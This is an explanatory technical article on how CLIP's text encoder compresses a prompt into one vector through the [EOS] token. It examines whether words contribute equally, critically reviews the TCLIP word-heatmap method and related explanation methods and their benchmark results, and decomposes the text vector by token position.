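# Do all words count equally in CLIP's text embedding? Token contributions and word-by-word explanations

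## How CLIP turns a prompt into one vector

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that scores how well a text fits an image. OpenAI released it in 2021, and *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) describes how it was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. People use it to sort images into categories and to search image collections by description, and image generators such as Stable Diffusion use its text half to process prompts. To score a prompt, CLIP compresses the whole text into a single vector, which is a list of numbers. The prompt "a black dog" yields one vector, with no separate entry for "black".

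This makes it hard to explain a CLIP score word by word. Some explanation methods draw a heatmap over the image for each word and assume that all the words contribute equally to the vector. Khan and Lee (2026), in *What does CLIP see per token?*, name this assumption as a limitation of their own method, TCLIP. How much it matters depends on how CLIP combines the words into the vector.

### Two encoders and one score

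CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a vector, and the two vectors have the same length, so CLIP can compare them directly. The comparison is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s(I,T)=\frac{v\cdot t}{\|v\|\,\|t\|}$$

Here $v$ is the vector for image $I$ and $t$ is the vector for text $T$. The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The score depends only on direction because the division cancels out both vectors' lengths.

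The image encoder in many CLIP versions is a Vision Transformer. It cuts the image into square patches, adds an extra token, [CLS], that collects information from all of them, and takes the image vector from that token. The text encoder similarly takes the text vector from an end token, [EOS].

Training adjusts both encoders together. Radford and colleagues fed CLIP batches of $N$ image-text pairs, with $N$ = 32,768. Of the $N^2$ possible combinations in a batch, $N$ are real pairs, and training pushes their cosines up while it pushes the cosines of the other $N^2-N$ down. With $v_i$ and $t_i$ scaled to length 1, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

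$$-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{\alpha\, v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{\alpha\, v_i\cdot t_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\alpha\, v_i\cdot t_i}}{\sum_{j}e^{\alpha\, v_j\cdot t_i}}\right)$$

The first term rewards picking the right text for an image, and the second rewards picking the right image for a text. The scale $\alpha$ is learned, and Radford and colleagues capped it at 100. At that cap, a difference of 0.01 in cosine multiplies the odds between two candidate texts by $e$, about 2.7. A word that changes the cosine only slightly can therefore still determine which text gets the highest probability.

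Radford and colleagues first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, but this was slow. Their language model learned to recognise the categories of ImageNet, a standard image classification test, three times more slowly than a simpler model that predicted the caption's words without regard to order. Switching the simpler model to the contrastive task, in which it only has to match each text "as a whole" to its image, made it another four times more efficient. The contrastive loss therefore doesn't require every word to affect the vector. If "dog" is enough to separate a photo from the rest of its batch, the model has little reason to encode "black", but the colour becomes useful when the batch contains several dogs.

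### From "a black dog" to a vector

The text encoder is a transformer, the type of network also used in large language models. Its base version has 12 layers and 63 million parameters, and works with vectors of 512 numbers.

A tokenizer first converts the prompt to lower case and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 49,152 entries. The prompt "a black dog" becomes three tokens, one per word. The tokenizer adds a start token, [SOS], and an end token, [EOS], which makes five, and fills the remaining positions with padding. Radford and colleagues give the maximum length as 76, while *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) uses 77 positions for Stable Diffusion's CLIP encoder.

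The encoder looks up a learned vector for each token and adds another learned vector for its position. The sum is the token's first hidden state, $h_i^0=E(x_i)+p_i$, where $x_i$ is the token at position $i$. So the word "dog" starts as a slightly different vector in "a dog" than in "a black dog".

The 12 layers then update these hidden states. Each layer has an attention step, which is the only step that moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which transforms each token's state separately. Both steps add their result to the existing state.

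For attention, the encoder computes three vectors from each hidden state: a query, a key and a value. The weight with which position $m$ takes in the value from position $n$ depends on how well the query at $m$ matches the key at $n$:

$$a_{m,n}=\frac{\exp(q_m\cdot k_n/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j\le m}\exp(q_m\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})},\qquad n\le m$$

Here $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The weights $a_{m,n}$ for position $m$ add up to 1. Attention transforms the weighted sum $\sum_n a_{m,n}v_n$, where $v_n$ is now the value vector at position $n$, and adds the result to the state at $m$. The base model runs eight of these computations, called heads, in parallel in every layer, each with its own learned weights.

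The restriction $n\le m$ is the causal mask: a token can draw information only from itself and from earlier tokens. Language models need such a mask because they predict the next word. CLIP does not predict words, and Radford and colleagues kept the mask only so that they could later start from a pre-trained language model or add a language-modelling task, which they left for future work. For the example prompt the mask has this effect:

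| Token | Can draw information from |
|---|---|
| [SOS] | [SOS] |
| "a" | [SOS], "a" |
| "black" | [SOS], "a", "black" |
| "dog" | [SOS], "a", "black", "dog" |
| [EOS] | [SOS], "a", "black", "dog", [EOS] |

[SOS] can attend only to itself, so its hidden state at each layer is the same for every prompt. When "black" comes before "dog", it receives no information from "dog", so CLIP can encode that the dog is black only at "dog" or at [EOS]. In "a dog that is black", the roles reverse, and CLIP can already encode this at "black".

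After the last layer the encoder takes the hidden state at [EOS], applies layer normalisation and multiplies the result by a learned matrix $W_t$, the text projection:

$$t=W_t^{\top}\,\mathrm{LN}\!\left(h^{12}_{\text{EOS}}\right),\qquad \mathrm{LN}(h)=\gamma\odot\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the numbers in $h$, while $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The vector $t$ is the final projected embedding that CLIP compares with the image. An adapted copy of the CLIP code on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has the same steps and locates [EOS] as the highest token number in the sequence. *TuneVLSeg* (Adhikari, Thapaliya and colleagues, 2024) omits the layer normalisation from the formula. This shorthand is convenient, but the division by $\sigma$ matters when splitting $t$ among the words, because it makes the size of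 each part depend on all the others.

### What reading from [EOS] implies

In CLIP's transformer, a word affects $t$ only through what attention carries from it to [EOS] over 12 layers, with weights that change from prompt to prompt. An encoder that instead averaged word vectors would, by construction, give every word a nearly equal share. The pseudocode of Radford and colleagues also allows for a bag-of-words encoder in place of the transformer.

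Replacing the [EOS] output with an average over all tokens might not make the words count equally either. *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) reports a test of this change on Long-CLIP, a version of CLIP retrained for long captions. Retrieval accuracy fell by about 2%. Swapping the first and fourth sentences of a caption lowered accuracy by 11.0%, compared with 10.4% for the usual [EOS] output, so the averaged model depended on word order at least as much. Each token passes through the attention layers before the averaging, and equal weights at the end do not undo the effects of those layers.

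CLIP discards the hidden states that its twelfth and last text layer computes for "a", "black" and "dog". In that layer, [EOS] draws on the words' states from the eleventh layer. On the image side, *Fine-grained CLIP fine-tuning with self-annotated region alignment* (2026) points out that contrastive training also leaves the final patch features unused, and attributes their weakness at matching local content to this. A method that compares last-layer word states with last-layer patch states therefore relies on two sets of vectors that training never compared.

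Tokens after [EOS] cannot affect the embedding, because the causal mask gives them an attention weight of zero. The score for "a black dog" is the same whether 2 or 72 padding tokens follow it. As Yu and colleagues note, the encoder has no separate mask for padding, and the padding positions do pick up information from the words before them. Stable Diffusion uses the hidden states of all 77 positions, so results about padding in image generators do not carry over to CLIP's score.

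Most of this also applies to models closely based on CLIP. OpenCLIP follows the original design but uses different training data. Long-CLIP keeps the first 20 position vectors and stretches the other 57 by a factor of four, giving 248 positions.

Google's SigLIP departs further from CLIP, in both its training loss and its text encoder. *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) replaced the competition within a batch with a separate yes-or-no decision for each image-text pair. The configuration file for a base SigLIP model on Hugging Face turns off the causal mask, sets the length to 64 tokens and takes the output from the last position. According to Hugging Face's *SigLIP* documentation page, the input has no start token and is padded to the full length with repeated end tokens, as in training. The output position for a short prompt is therefore a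 padding position. Like CLIP, SigLIP does not average its words, but "black" can draw on "dog" and the tokens after the prompt affect the result, so arguments that rest on CLIP's causal mask fail for SigLIP.

### Three meanings of "equal contribution"

The statement that all tokens contribute equally can be about the vector, the score or an explanation method. These claims are easy to confuse, and evidence against one is not necessarily evidence against the others.

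Take the vector first. Because every layer adds to the hidden state, the state at [EOS] is a sum, leaving aside constant terms:

$$h^{12}_{\text{EOS}}=h^{0}_{\text{EOS}}+\sum_{l=1}^{12}\Big(\sum_{n}c^{\,l}_{n}+f^{\,l}\Big)$$

Here $c^{\,l}_n$, the direct contribution of position $n$ in layer $l$, is what attention writes into [EOS] from that position, summed over the heads, and $f^{\,l}$ is the output of the feed-forward step. *TraceCLIP* (2026) uses the same decomposition in the image encoder to isolate what each patch writes into [CLS]. Tokens would count equally in this sense if their direct contributions were equally large. Attention weights are partial evidence of this. With five tokens, equal attention would be 0.2 for each, but *CLIP Tricks You* (2026) reports that CLIP's text token gives excessive attention to [SOS]. The contribution also depends on the value vector, so a token with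 a high weight and a short value vector writes little into [EOS].

Direct contributions also belong to positions, which are not quite the same as words. After the first layer, the state at "dog" already contains some information from "black", so [EOS] receives information from both words when it attends to "dog". A 12-layer encoder has 12 routes from "dog" to [EOS], all direct, one for each layer at which the step can occur. It has 78 routes from "black" to [EOS], 66 of which pass through "dog". The number of routes does not determine how much information they carry, but it shows how a word could have a small direct contribution and a large effect.

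The effect on the score is a separate matter. One can measure it by removing a token and scoring the prompt again:

$$\Delta_i(I)=s(I,T)-s(I,T_{\setminus i})$$

where $T_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without token $i$. This quantity depends on the image. For a photo of a black dog, removing "black" should lower the score; for a photo of a brown dog it should raise it. It depends on the other words as well. Radford and colleagues observed that "boxer" alone could mean a dog breed or an athlete, and that adding "a type of pet" to the prompt helped on a dataset of pet breeds. The same phrase presumably does less for an unambiguous name. Even filler has an effect: the template "A photo of a" in front of the category name raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3%.

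Deletion tests and attribution methods, which divide a score among its inputs, are relevant to this second claim. The retrieval experiments in *CLIP Is Shortsighted* are also relevant, since they move informative text to later positions or remove it, but they use sentences rather than single words. Deletion is flawed because it also moves every later token up one position and removes a source of information for those tokens, so $\Delta_i$ combines the loss of the word with changes in the later tokens.

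[SOS] may contribute a lot directly to [EOS], but its hidden state is the same for every prompt, so that state cannot carry information that distinguishes "a black dog" from "a white cat". A large direct contribution therefore doesn't prove that a token helps CLIP choose between two texts.

Equal weight in an explanation method is different again, since it is a choice made by the designer of the method and one can check it by reading the formula. *ABE-CLIP* (2025), which aims to improve the matching of attributes to objects, has a clear example in its base score:

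$$S_{\text{base}}(I,T)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

For each of the $M$ text tokens, $\phi_i$ is the average cosine similarity between the token and the image patches most similar to it. Every token has weight $1/M$, regardless of how much it contributes to CLIP's own score. Khan and Lee acknowledge that TCLIP is similar, "effectively assuming an equal initial contribution from all text tokens".

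A formula can give every token the same weight without assuming that all tokens count equally. *Semantic Token Reweighting for Interpretable and Controllable Text Embeddings in CLIP* (Kim, Shim and colleagues, 2024) multiplies each token's share of attention by an adjustable weight, which is 1 by default. When all the weights are 1, CLIP's own attention is unchanged, however uneven it is.

Whether equal weighting misleads depends on what the explanation is for. A heatmap that only locates the image region matching "dog" doesn't need to estimate how much "dog" added to the score. But the weights must match the words' measured effects if a reader compares the maps for "a", "black" and "dog" to judge which word mattered most, or if a method adds the maps up to account for the score. Localisation tests can't show that the weights match, because a map can mark the dog exactly whether the word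 contributed most of the score or almost none of it.

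## Heatmaps for single words and where they assume equal contribution

Most methods that explain CLIP with heatmaps draw one map for the whole prompt. For "a woman with her dog and cat", such a map may highlight only the most prominent of the three, and it can't show which region CLIP connects with "dog". TCLIP (Token CLIP) draws a separate map for each word by comparing the word's vector with the vector of each patch. This comparison relies on the assumption that all words contribute equally. Khan and Lee designed TCLIP to work on an existing CLIP model without retraining or the gradient calculations that many earlier methods need.

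### How TCLIP builds a heatmap

TCLIP keeps the last-layer hidden states of all patches and all tokens, as the rows of two matrices $H_{\text{img}}$ and $H_{\text{text}}$. It multiplies them by the projection matrices that CLIP itself applies only to [CLS] and [EOS]:

$$I'=H_{\text{img}}W_{\text{img}},\qquad T'=H_{\text{text}}W_{\text{text}}$$

It then removes the rows for [CLS], [SOS], [EOS] and padding. Khan and Lee tested the method on ViT-B/32, a CLIP version whose image encoder cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 7 × 7 = 49 patches. For the prompt "a black dog", this leaves 49 patch rows and three word rows. TCLIP scales every row to length 1 and multiplies the two matrices:

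$$S=\hat{T}\,\hat{I}^{\top},\qquad S_{ij}=\frac{T_i\cdot I_j}{\|T_i\|\,\|I_j\|}$$

Each entry $S_{ij}$ is the cosine between word $i$ and patch $j$. The row for "dog" has 49 numbers. Putting them back into a 7 × 7 grid and enlarging it to the size of the picture gives a rough heatmap.

The remaining steps clean up this map. TCLIP repeats the calculation on 25 copies of the image, shifted by several distances in eight directions. It moves the maps back into place and takes a trimmed mean at each pixel, an average that excludes the most extreme values. Next it fits two bell curves to the values in the word's map, one for the background and one for the object, and uses the point where they cross as a threshold. It replaces values below the threshold with the lowest value in the row. Finally, it applies a light blur to soften the blocky edges.

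TCLIP sets this threshold separately for each word and always fits two curves, so even a word with no visible counterpart tends to get a bright region. In the example of the woman and her pets, "with" produces a focused spot that bridges the woman and the animals. Khan and Lee take this as a sign that TCLIP has located the relation between the woman and her pets. They may be right, but the spot is weak evidence that "with" contributed much to the score, because the threshold makes a focused spot likely for any word.

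### Where the assumption enters

Khan and Lee say that TCLIP assumes equal contribution because it "computes relevance based on the final projected embeddings". They mean the projected vectors of the individual words, not the [EOS] vector that CLIP compares with the image. They suggest weighting the words by CLIP's attention in future versions.

The problem comes partly from scaling the rows. Dividing by $\|T_i\|$ discards the length of each word's vector, so if the vector for "black" were ten times as long, its row in $S$ would be the same. Keeping the lengths wouldn't be enough to fix this, because the last-layer state of "black" isn't used to compute [EOS], and its length therefore doesn't measure how much the word contributed to [EOS].

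The other source is the relation between $S$ and CLIP's score. The entries of $S$ need not add up to the score or average to it. The score is the cosine between the projected [CLS] and [EOS] vectors, and TCLIP removes both before it computes $S$. Khan and Lee nevertheless describe the matrix as "decomposing the global CLIP score into a transparent grid of visual-linguistic alignments", which implies that the entries add up to the score.

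The entries would add up in a different kind of model. Xiao (2025), in *Text-Image Global Contrastive Alignment and Token-Patch Local Alignment*, a blog post by the company Jina AI, assumes that the text vector $u$ is the average of $M$ word vectors and the image vector $v$ the average of $K$ patch vectors. Then

$$u\cdot v=\frac{1}{MK}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sum_{k=1}^{K}u_m\cdot v_k$$

and each word-patch pair has a definite share in the result. CLIP takes its vectors from [EOS] and [CLS] instead of averaging, so this equation doesn't describe it. Even in an averaging model, the equation holds only for vectors of their original length. Suppose two word vectors point in the same direction, one with length 3 and the other with length 0.5. Their shares would then differ by a factor of six, but after scaling, their rows would be identical.

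*ABE-CLIP* avoids this difficulty by replacing CLIP's score with its own average, whose parts add up by design. But explaining that new score does not explain the score CLIP computes.

### What training does to the word vectors

There is a further reason to be careful with $S$. CLIP discards the last-layer state $h_i^{12}$ of every text token except [EOS], so its loss $\mathcal{L}$ does not depend on that state:

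$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h_i^{12}}=0\qquad (i\neq \text{EOS})$$

Training therefore never corrects the last-layer state of "dog" directly.

Training does shape a word's last-layer state indirectly. The last layer's key and value weights learn from the words, because [EOS] attends to them there. But its query weights and feed-forward step are trained only through their effect at [EOS]. CLIP applies the same weights to "dog", but training never tested their output at that position. The same is true of the last-layer patch states on the image side.

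So the loss does not require the projected vector of "dog" to lie near patches that show a dog. *Open Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation with Patch Aligned Contrastive Learning* (2022) reports a test of the image half of TCLIP's comparison, run on Pascal VOC, a set of photos with outlined objects. CLIP had low accuracy when it classified individual patches by comparing them with text vectors for whole prompts. Further training aimed at the patches raised accuracy considerably.

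Some alignment can still appear as a side effect. Xiao looked at word-patch maps from jina-clip-v2, a related model, and found that words such as "moon" and "branches" matched the right parts of the picture. He suggests two causes. Words and visual patterns that often occur together in training may end up with similar vectors, and attention between patches may give distinctive parts, such as a dog's face, a stable representation. He also found the maps noisy and inconsistent, and regards them as a trick for inspecting the model after the fact. How well such maps work therefore has to be tested.

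### Tests on class names

Khan and Lee tested TCLIP on two collections of annotated photos. The first was the COCO validation set, which has 5,000 images and 80 object categories. They turned each heatmap into a box by automatically separating bright areas from dark ones and drawing a rectangle around the largest bright area. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the annotated box was more than half of the area that the two covered together. TCLIP's box accuracy was 19.07%, against 12.82% for HilaCAM and 12.73% for gScoreCAM, two gradient-based methods on the same CLIP version. ScoreCAM reached 20.43% with a different, convolutional version of CLIP, but it ran the model 3,073 times per heatmap, compared with 25 times for TCLIP. TCLIP was therefore nearly as accurate as ScoreCAM with far fewer runs, although about four in five of its boxes were wrong.

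The second collection, ImageNet-S, has outlines of objects in ImageNet photos. In the pointing game, the brightest point of TCLIP's map fell inside the object in 77.5% of cases. Its mask IoU, which measures how well the bright area and the object's outline overlap, was 0.3817. The next best method in the comparison was CLIPSurgery, which modifies CLIP's architecture to get cleaner maps. It scored 57.5% in the pointing game and 0.3471 on mask IoU, but it labelled more pixels correctly than TCLIP (75.46% against 69.25%).

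Khan and Lee call the pointing-game result a new state of the art, but the gradient-based method in *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) had already scored higher on the same dataset, at 0.8899. The comparison in the TCLIP paper includes that method's segmentation results but omits its pointing-game result. Nearly all the ImageNet-S figures for the other methods match those published in *Grad-ECLIP*, where the default model was ViT-B/16, a CLIP version with smaller patches. The comparison therefore seems to mix two CLIP versions. TCLIP's mask IoU is much higher than Grad-ECLIP's 0.2869, but some of that lead could come from the difference in CLIP versions.

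Khan and Lee note that most COCO categories have one-word names, which they see as a good fit for a word-by-word method. But this also means that most of the prompts in these tests are single words, so the tests cannot show whether words in a longer prompt contribute equally.

The measures would not detect a wrong weight either. Multiplying every value in the map for "dog" by 0.1 doesn't move the brightest point, and the automatic threshold shrinks along with the values, so the box stays the same.

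Category names with several tokens are the exception. Khan and Lee averaged the heatmaps for these, so for "hot dog" the map for "hot" counts as much as the map for "dog". Because of the causal mask, the state at "dog" can include information from "hot", but the state at "hot" contains no information about "dog" and may well relate to heat. Equal weights could therefore make the averaged heatmap worse, but such names are few, and the paper does not compare different weightings for them.

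Finding the object is also different from finding what the model used, and *Grad-ECLIP* gives an example. CLIPSurgery matched the objects' outlines better than MaskCLIP, with a mask IoU of 0.3471 against 0.2481. But removing the pixels MaskCLIP highlighted lowered CLIP's classification accuracy faster than removing those CLIPSurgery highlighted, which suggests that MaskCLIP's pixels mattered more to CLIP. CLIPSurgery did better when the test added pixels instead of removing them.

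Khan and Lee show heatmaps for longer prompts. When they reversed a prompt about two objects, one to the left of the other, the maps for the nouns stayed on the correct objects. Maps for colour words such as "green" and shape words such as "circular" also highlighted fitting regions. Khan and Lee chose these examples and give no success rate. The maps also show which region a word matches rather than how much the word contributes to the embedding.

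### Tests on full captions

Earlier papers had already used the core operation of TCLIP. In *Exploring Visual Explanations for Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2022) compared patches with the text vector of a whole prompt and called the result an Image-Text Similarity Map (ITSM). In *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024) applied the operation to the individual words of full captions. Like TCLIP, they projected the states of all words and patches and multiplied them in pairs, but they did not use shifted copies or a threshold. They compared ITSM with their own interaction attributions, which use gradients to divide the score among word-patch pairs.

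For the pointing game, they used about 3,500 image-caption pairs from COCO. They selected objects that are mentioned in the caption, appear only once in the image and have a bounding box larger than one patch. They then checked whether the patch with the highest value for the object's word or words lay inside the box.

They also tested which parts of the input affect the score. In the deletion tests, they removed patches or text tokens one at a time, starting with those the method ranked highest, and recorded how the score fell. In the insertion tests, they added them in the same order. The table shows the results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. All rows except the first give the area under the score curve, which should be low for deletion and high for insertion.

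| Test on COCO captions | ITSM, last layer | ITSM, second-last layer | Interaction attributions | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing-game accuracy (%) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 79.0 | – |
| Patch deletion (lower is better) | 23.97 | 20.91 | 16.33 | 20.47 |
| Patch insertion (higher is better) | 16.24 | 20.60 | 24.43 | 20.47 |
| Text-token deletion (lower is better) | 1.15 | 1.30 | 1.06 | 1.31 |
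| Text-token insertion (higher is better) | 0.99 | 0.92 | 1.06 | 0.96 |

Last-layer ITSM, the version closest to TCLIP, found the object in only about one case in five. On Flickr30k, another set of captioned photos, it found the object in 23.3% of cases, compared with 72.1% for interaction attributions. Moeller and colleagues also further tuned three CLIP models that other groups had trained on different data. With these models, last-layer ITSM did somewhat better on COCO, at 30.3% to 38.7%, while interaction attributions reached at least 74.6% on each.

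The choice of layer matters, but the missing training signal in the last layer doesn't explain the poor results by itself. Training does act on the second-last layer's states, so that layer should be consistently better if the missing signal were the only problem. It was better at pointing for OpenAI's model, but for another model, trained on a dataset called DFN, using it lowered accuracy from 34.5% to 23.0%.

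On the image side, last-layer ITSM did worse than a random order. A ranking with no information would perform like the random one, so a ranking that does clearly worse must contain information, but with the wrong sign. If the ranking is reversed, deleting patches produces the same partly empty images as inserting them in the original order, only in the opposite sequence, so the area under the curve should be the same. By this reasoning, reversed ITSM would score about 16.24 on deletion and 23.97 on insertion, very close to the 16.33 and 24.43 of interaction attributions. The random order scored 20.47 on both tests, which fits this symmetry. The patches that matter most to the score thus seem to be those that ITSM ranks lowest.

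Removing the words that last-layer ITSM ranked highest lowered the score faster than removing words at random, but not as fast as removing the words ranked highest by interaction attributions. So the similarities contain some information about which words count, even though neither ITSM nor TCLIP is designed to measure this. A random order is a weak baseline, though, because captions are full of words like "a" and "on", and any method that tends to rank nouns above them should beat it.

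TCLIP's 77.5% and ITSM's 21.4% are not directly comparable. Khan and Lee used category names, mostly single words, while Moeller and colleagues used words inside captions. The images and CLIP versions also differed, the targets were outlines in one case and boxes in the other, and only TCLIP included a step to clean up the maps. Patch size alone probably does not explain TCLIP's higher figure, because with interaction attributions ViT-B/32 still reached 69.1% on COCO, compared with 79.0% for ViT-B/16.

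Objects in ImageNet-S are also easier to hit because they are larger. Li and colleagues measured the overlap between map and object using the best threshold for each image. For plain CLIP, the overlap was about 28% on ImageNet-S50, a version with 50 categories, and about 10% on COCO. If the thresholds included zero, which marks the whole image, the overlap can't be smaller than the object's share of the image. A random point would then hit the object in at most about 28% of ImageNet-S50 images. TCLIP's 77.5% is far above that, so its maps do find the objects on class names.

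### Maps that highlight the background

The wrong sign in the patch tests is consistent with reports from several groups that text-patch similarity can be lowest exactly where the object is.

The evidence for individual words comes from *Is CLIP ideal?* (Kang, Song and colleagues, 2025). They computed the cosine between every text token and every patch for a picture with a backpack and a glove, using four different sentences. Words for an object had low similarity to the patches that contained it. The highest value was between [EOS] and [CLS], the only pair that training aligns. Kang and colleagues did not correct the inversion because they fed the maps to a small trained network, which could learn to use them whether matching patches scored high or low. They illustrate the pattern with this one picture and do not report how often it occurs.

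*CLIP Tricks You* proposes LiteLVLM, a method that speeds up large vision-language models by discarding image patches. Its analysis used ViT-L/14 and RefCOCO, a dataset in which each phrase refers to one object in a photo. The object's patches mostly ranked near the bottom of the 576 patches in similarity to [EOS]. The paper then tested how well a separate model could outline the object from only some of the patches. The average score was 52.7 with the patches most similar to [EOS], 65.0 with random patches and 66.1 with the least similar patches. High similarity was clearly a bad guide to which patches to keep, but low similarity was hardly better than chance, so swapping the heatmap's colours would not be enough to make it a good one.

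In Li and colleagues' experiments, reversing the map helped much more. They subtracted the average similarity in the background from the average similarity on the object. For all five CLIP versions and all three datasets they tested, the difference was between about −16 and −27 on a scale from −100 to 100, meaning that similarity was higher in the background. For ViT-B/32 on ImageNet-S50, reversing the map raised its overlap with the object from 27.89% to 50.95%. *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training* (2023) also reports higher similarity in the background than on the object, along with many noisy bright spots in irrelevant places.

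Li and colleagues suspect that the inversion comes from how CLIP combines the patches into one image vector. They froze the model and trained new projection matrices with three ways of combining patches. The overlap was 17.90% with CLIP's own attention-based method and 19.14% with a plain average. Taking the strongest value in each dimension instead raised it to 35.45% and made the contrast between object and background positive. Replacing the image encoder with one that has better attention maps did not remove the inversion. *CLIP Tricks You* suggests a related cause, that object patches receive a weaker training signal because [CLS] attends to them less. Either account could explain why object patches move away from the text vector, but both were developed for [EOS], and it is less clear what they imply for the vectors of single words.

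This leaves a conflict with TCLIP. Using the same CLIP version, ViT-B/32, on ImageNet photos, Li and colleagues found inverted maps, while Khan and Lee found maps that usually point to the object.

Both results could be correct, because Li and colleagues and *CLIP Tricks You* compared patches with the vector for a whole text, while TCLIP uses the vectors of individual words. But Kang and colleagues and Moeller and colleagues also used word vectors, and their results were poor or inverted. They took their words from sentences, where a word's state also contains information from the words before it. In a one-word prompt, the state contains information only from the word itself and [SOS]. Perhaps word vectors locate objects well when the word is the whole prompt and less well when it is part of a caption. The TCLIP paper's examples with longer prompts seem to contradict this, but they were selected.

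TCLIP's clean-up steps probably explain part of the gap with Moeller and colleagues. The pointing game depends on a single patch, so one bright spot in the background can cause a miss. Averaging over 25 shifted images should remove many such spots, but it cannot correct an inverted map. If the background is brighter than the object in most of the shifted images, it will also be brighter in their average, and the threshold will keep the background.

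The layer normalisation that CLIP applies before the projection is a less visible candidate. It rescales and shifts each dimension separately, so it can change which patches are closest to a word. Khan and Lee's equations apply the projection directly to the hidden states. Kang and colleagues' published pseudocode includes neither the normalisation nor the projection, although their text mentions a projection. Two implementations of what looks like the same formula may therefore compare different vectors.

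None of these papers tests the explanations against each other. To do so, one could run TCLIP on Moeller and colleagues' captions, with and without the shifted images and the layer normalisation, and measure whether the object or the background is brighter in the heatmap.

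## What the end token takes from each word

A word can affect CLIP's score only through the [EOS] state. That state is a sum of what each layer has added to it, so one can separate out each token position's contribution.

### Splitting the text vector by position

*Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) writes the image encoder's output vector as a sum over layers, attention heads and patches. The text encoder has the same kind of layers, so the same derivation applies, with [EOS] in place of [CLS] and words in place of patches.

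Let $m$ be the position of [EOS]. In layer $l$, head $r$ takes the state at position $n$ from the layer below, normalises it and multiplies it by a learned matrix $W^{l,r}$, which combines the head's value and output steps. The head then scales the result by the attention weight $a^{l,r}_{m,n}$ and adds it to the [EOS] state.

The final layer normalisation is not linear, because its divisor $\sigma$ depends on the whole state. But once CLIP has processed a prompt, $\sigma$ is a known number, and everything else is linear. A single matrix can subtract the mean, rescale and project:

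$$\Gamma=\frac{1}{\sigma}\,W_t^{\top}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\left(I-\tfrac{1}{D}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\right)$$

Here $D$ is the length of the hidden states, 512 in the base model, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The total direct contribution of position $n$ to the text vector is then

$$C_n=\Gamma\sum_{l=1}^{12}\sum_{r=1}^{8}a^{l,r}_{m,n}\,W^{l,r}\,\mathrm{LN}\!\left(h_n^{l-1}\right)$$

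and the whole vector is

$$t=\sum_{n=1}^{m}C_n+\Gamma\Big(h^0_m+\sum_{l=1}^{12}f^{\,l}\Big)+b$$

where $f^{\,l}$ is the output of the feed-forward step at [EOS] and $b$ collects the bias terms. "A black dog" has five positions including [SOS] and [EOS], so attention writes 480 separate terms into [EOS], 96 from each position.

Gandelsman and colleagues instead move only the normalisation's scaling into the projection and divide the rest, including the mean, equally among all the terms. The total is the same, but every term receives an identical addition unrelated to its token, which would be poorly suited to testing whether tokens contribute equally. The matrix $\Gamma$ avoids this addition by subtracting each term's own mean.

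If "a", "black" and "dog" contributed equally to the vector, their three $C_n$ would have the same length. Position $n$ adds $v\cdot C_n/(\|v\|\|t\|)$ to the cosine with an image vector $v$, so if the words contributed equally to that image's score, their products $v\cdot C_n$ would be the same. The architecture doesn't enforce either condition.

The sum is exact, but it doesn't assign everything to words. The feed-forward step at [EOS] works on a mixture of everything [EOS] has received so far, and because the step is nonlinear, there is no unique way to divide its output among the words. [EOS] also attends to itself, so from the second layer on, its own term $C_m$ can contain information that came from words in earlier layers.

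On the image side, both of these omissions are small. Gandelsman and colleagues replaced what the feed-forward steps write into [CLS] with its average over the ImageNet validation images, and classification accuracy fell by 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points in three OpenCLIP models. Doing the same to the term that [CLS] writes into itself lowered accuracy by about one point. All the attention layers before the last four also had little direct effect. The tests did not cover the text encoder or indirect effects, such as information that passes from one patch to another before reaching [CLS].

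### Most of the attention goes to the start token

Most available measurements of the text encoder are of attention weights, which are one factor in $C_n$. *CLIP Tricks You* measured how [EOS] distributes its attention in the last layer, using prompts that combined an instruction with a phrase for an object, as in "Please segment the player wearing green cleats". Averaged over the RefCOCO validation split, [SOS] received 0.68 of the attention, the instruction words 0.15 and the object phrase 0.14.

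These numbers must be totals for each group, although the paper's figure caption describes them as average scores for each text token. Attention weights add up to 1. If 0.15 and 0.14 were weights per word, the example's two instruction words and five other words would bring the sum to 1.68. As totals, the three numbers add up to 0.97, which leaves 0.03 for [EOS] itself and any tokens outside the groups.

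The distinction matters when comparing words. The paper notes that the referring words receive slightly less attention than the instruction words. But if the averages held for the example, "please" and "segment" would get 0.075 each and the other words only about 0.03 each, assuming one token per word. Part of this difference may come from position, because the instruction always comes first and *CLIP Is Shortsighted* found that attention from [EOS] declines along the prompt.

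*Text Embedding is Not All You Need* (Kim, Esmaeili and Qiu, 2024) reports a similar imbalance in the CLIP text encoder of Stable Diffusion. Over 100 prompts, [SOS] received on average 20 times as much attention as another token. The RefCOCO figures roughly agree, giving a ratio of about 16 for a seven-word prompt. Such attention sinks also occur in language models such as GPT-2, which direct much of their attention to a start token.

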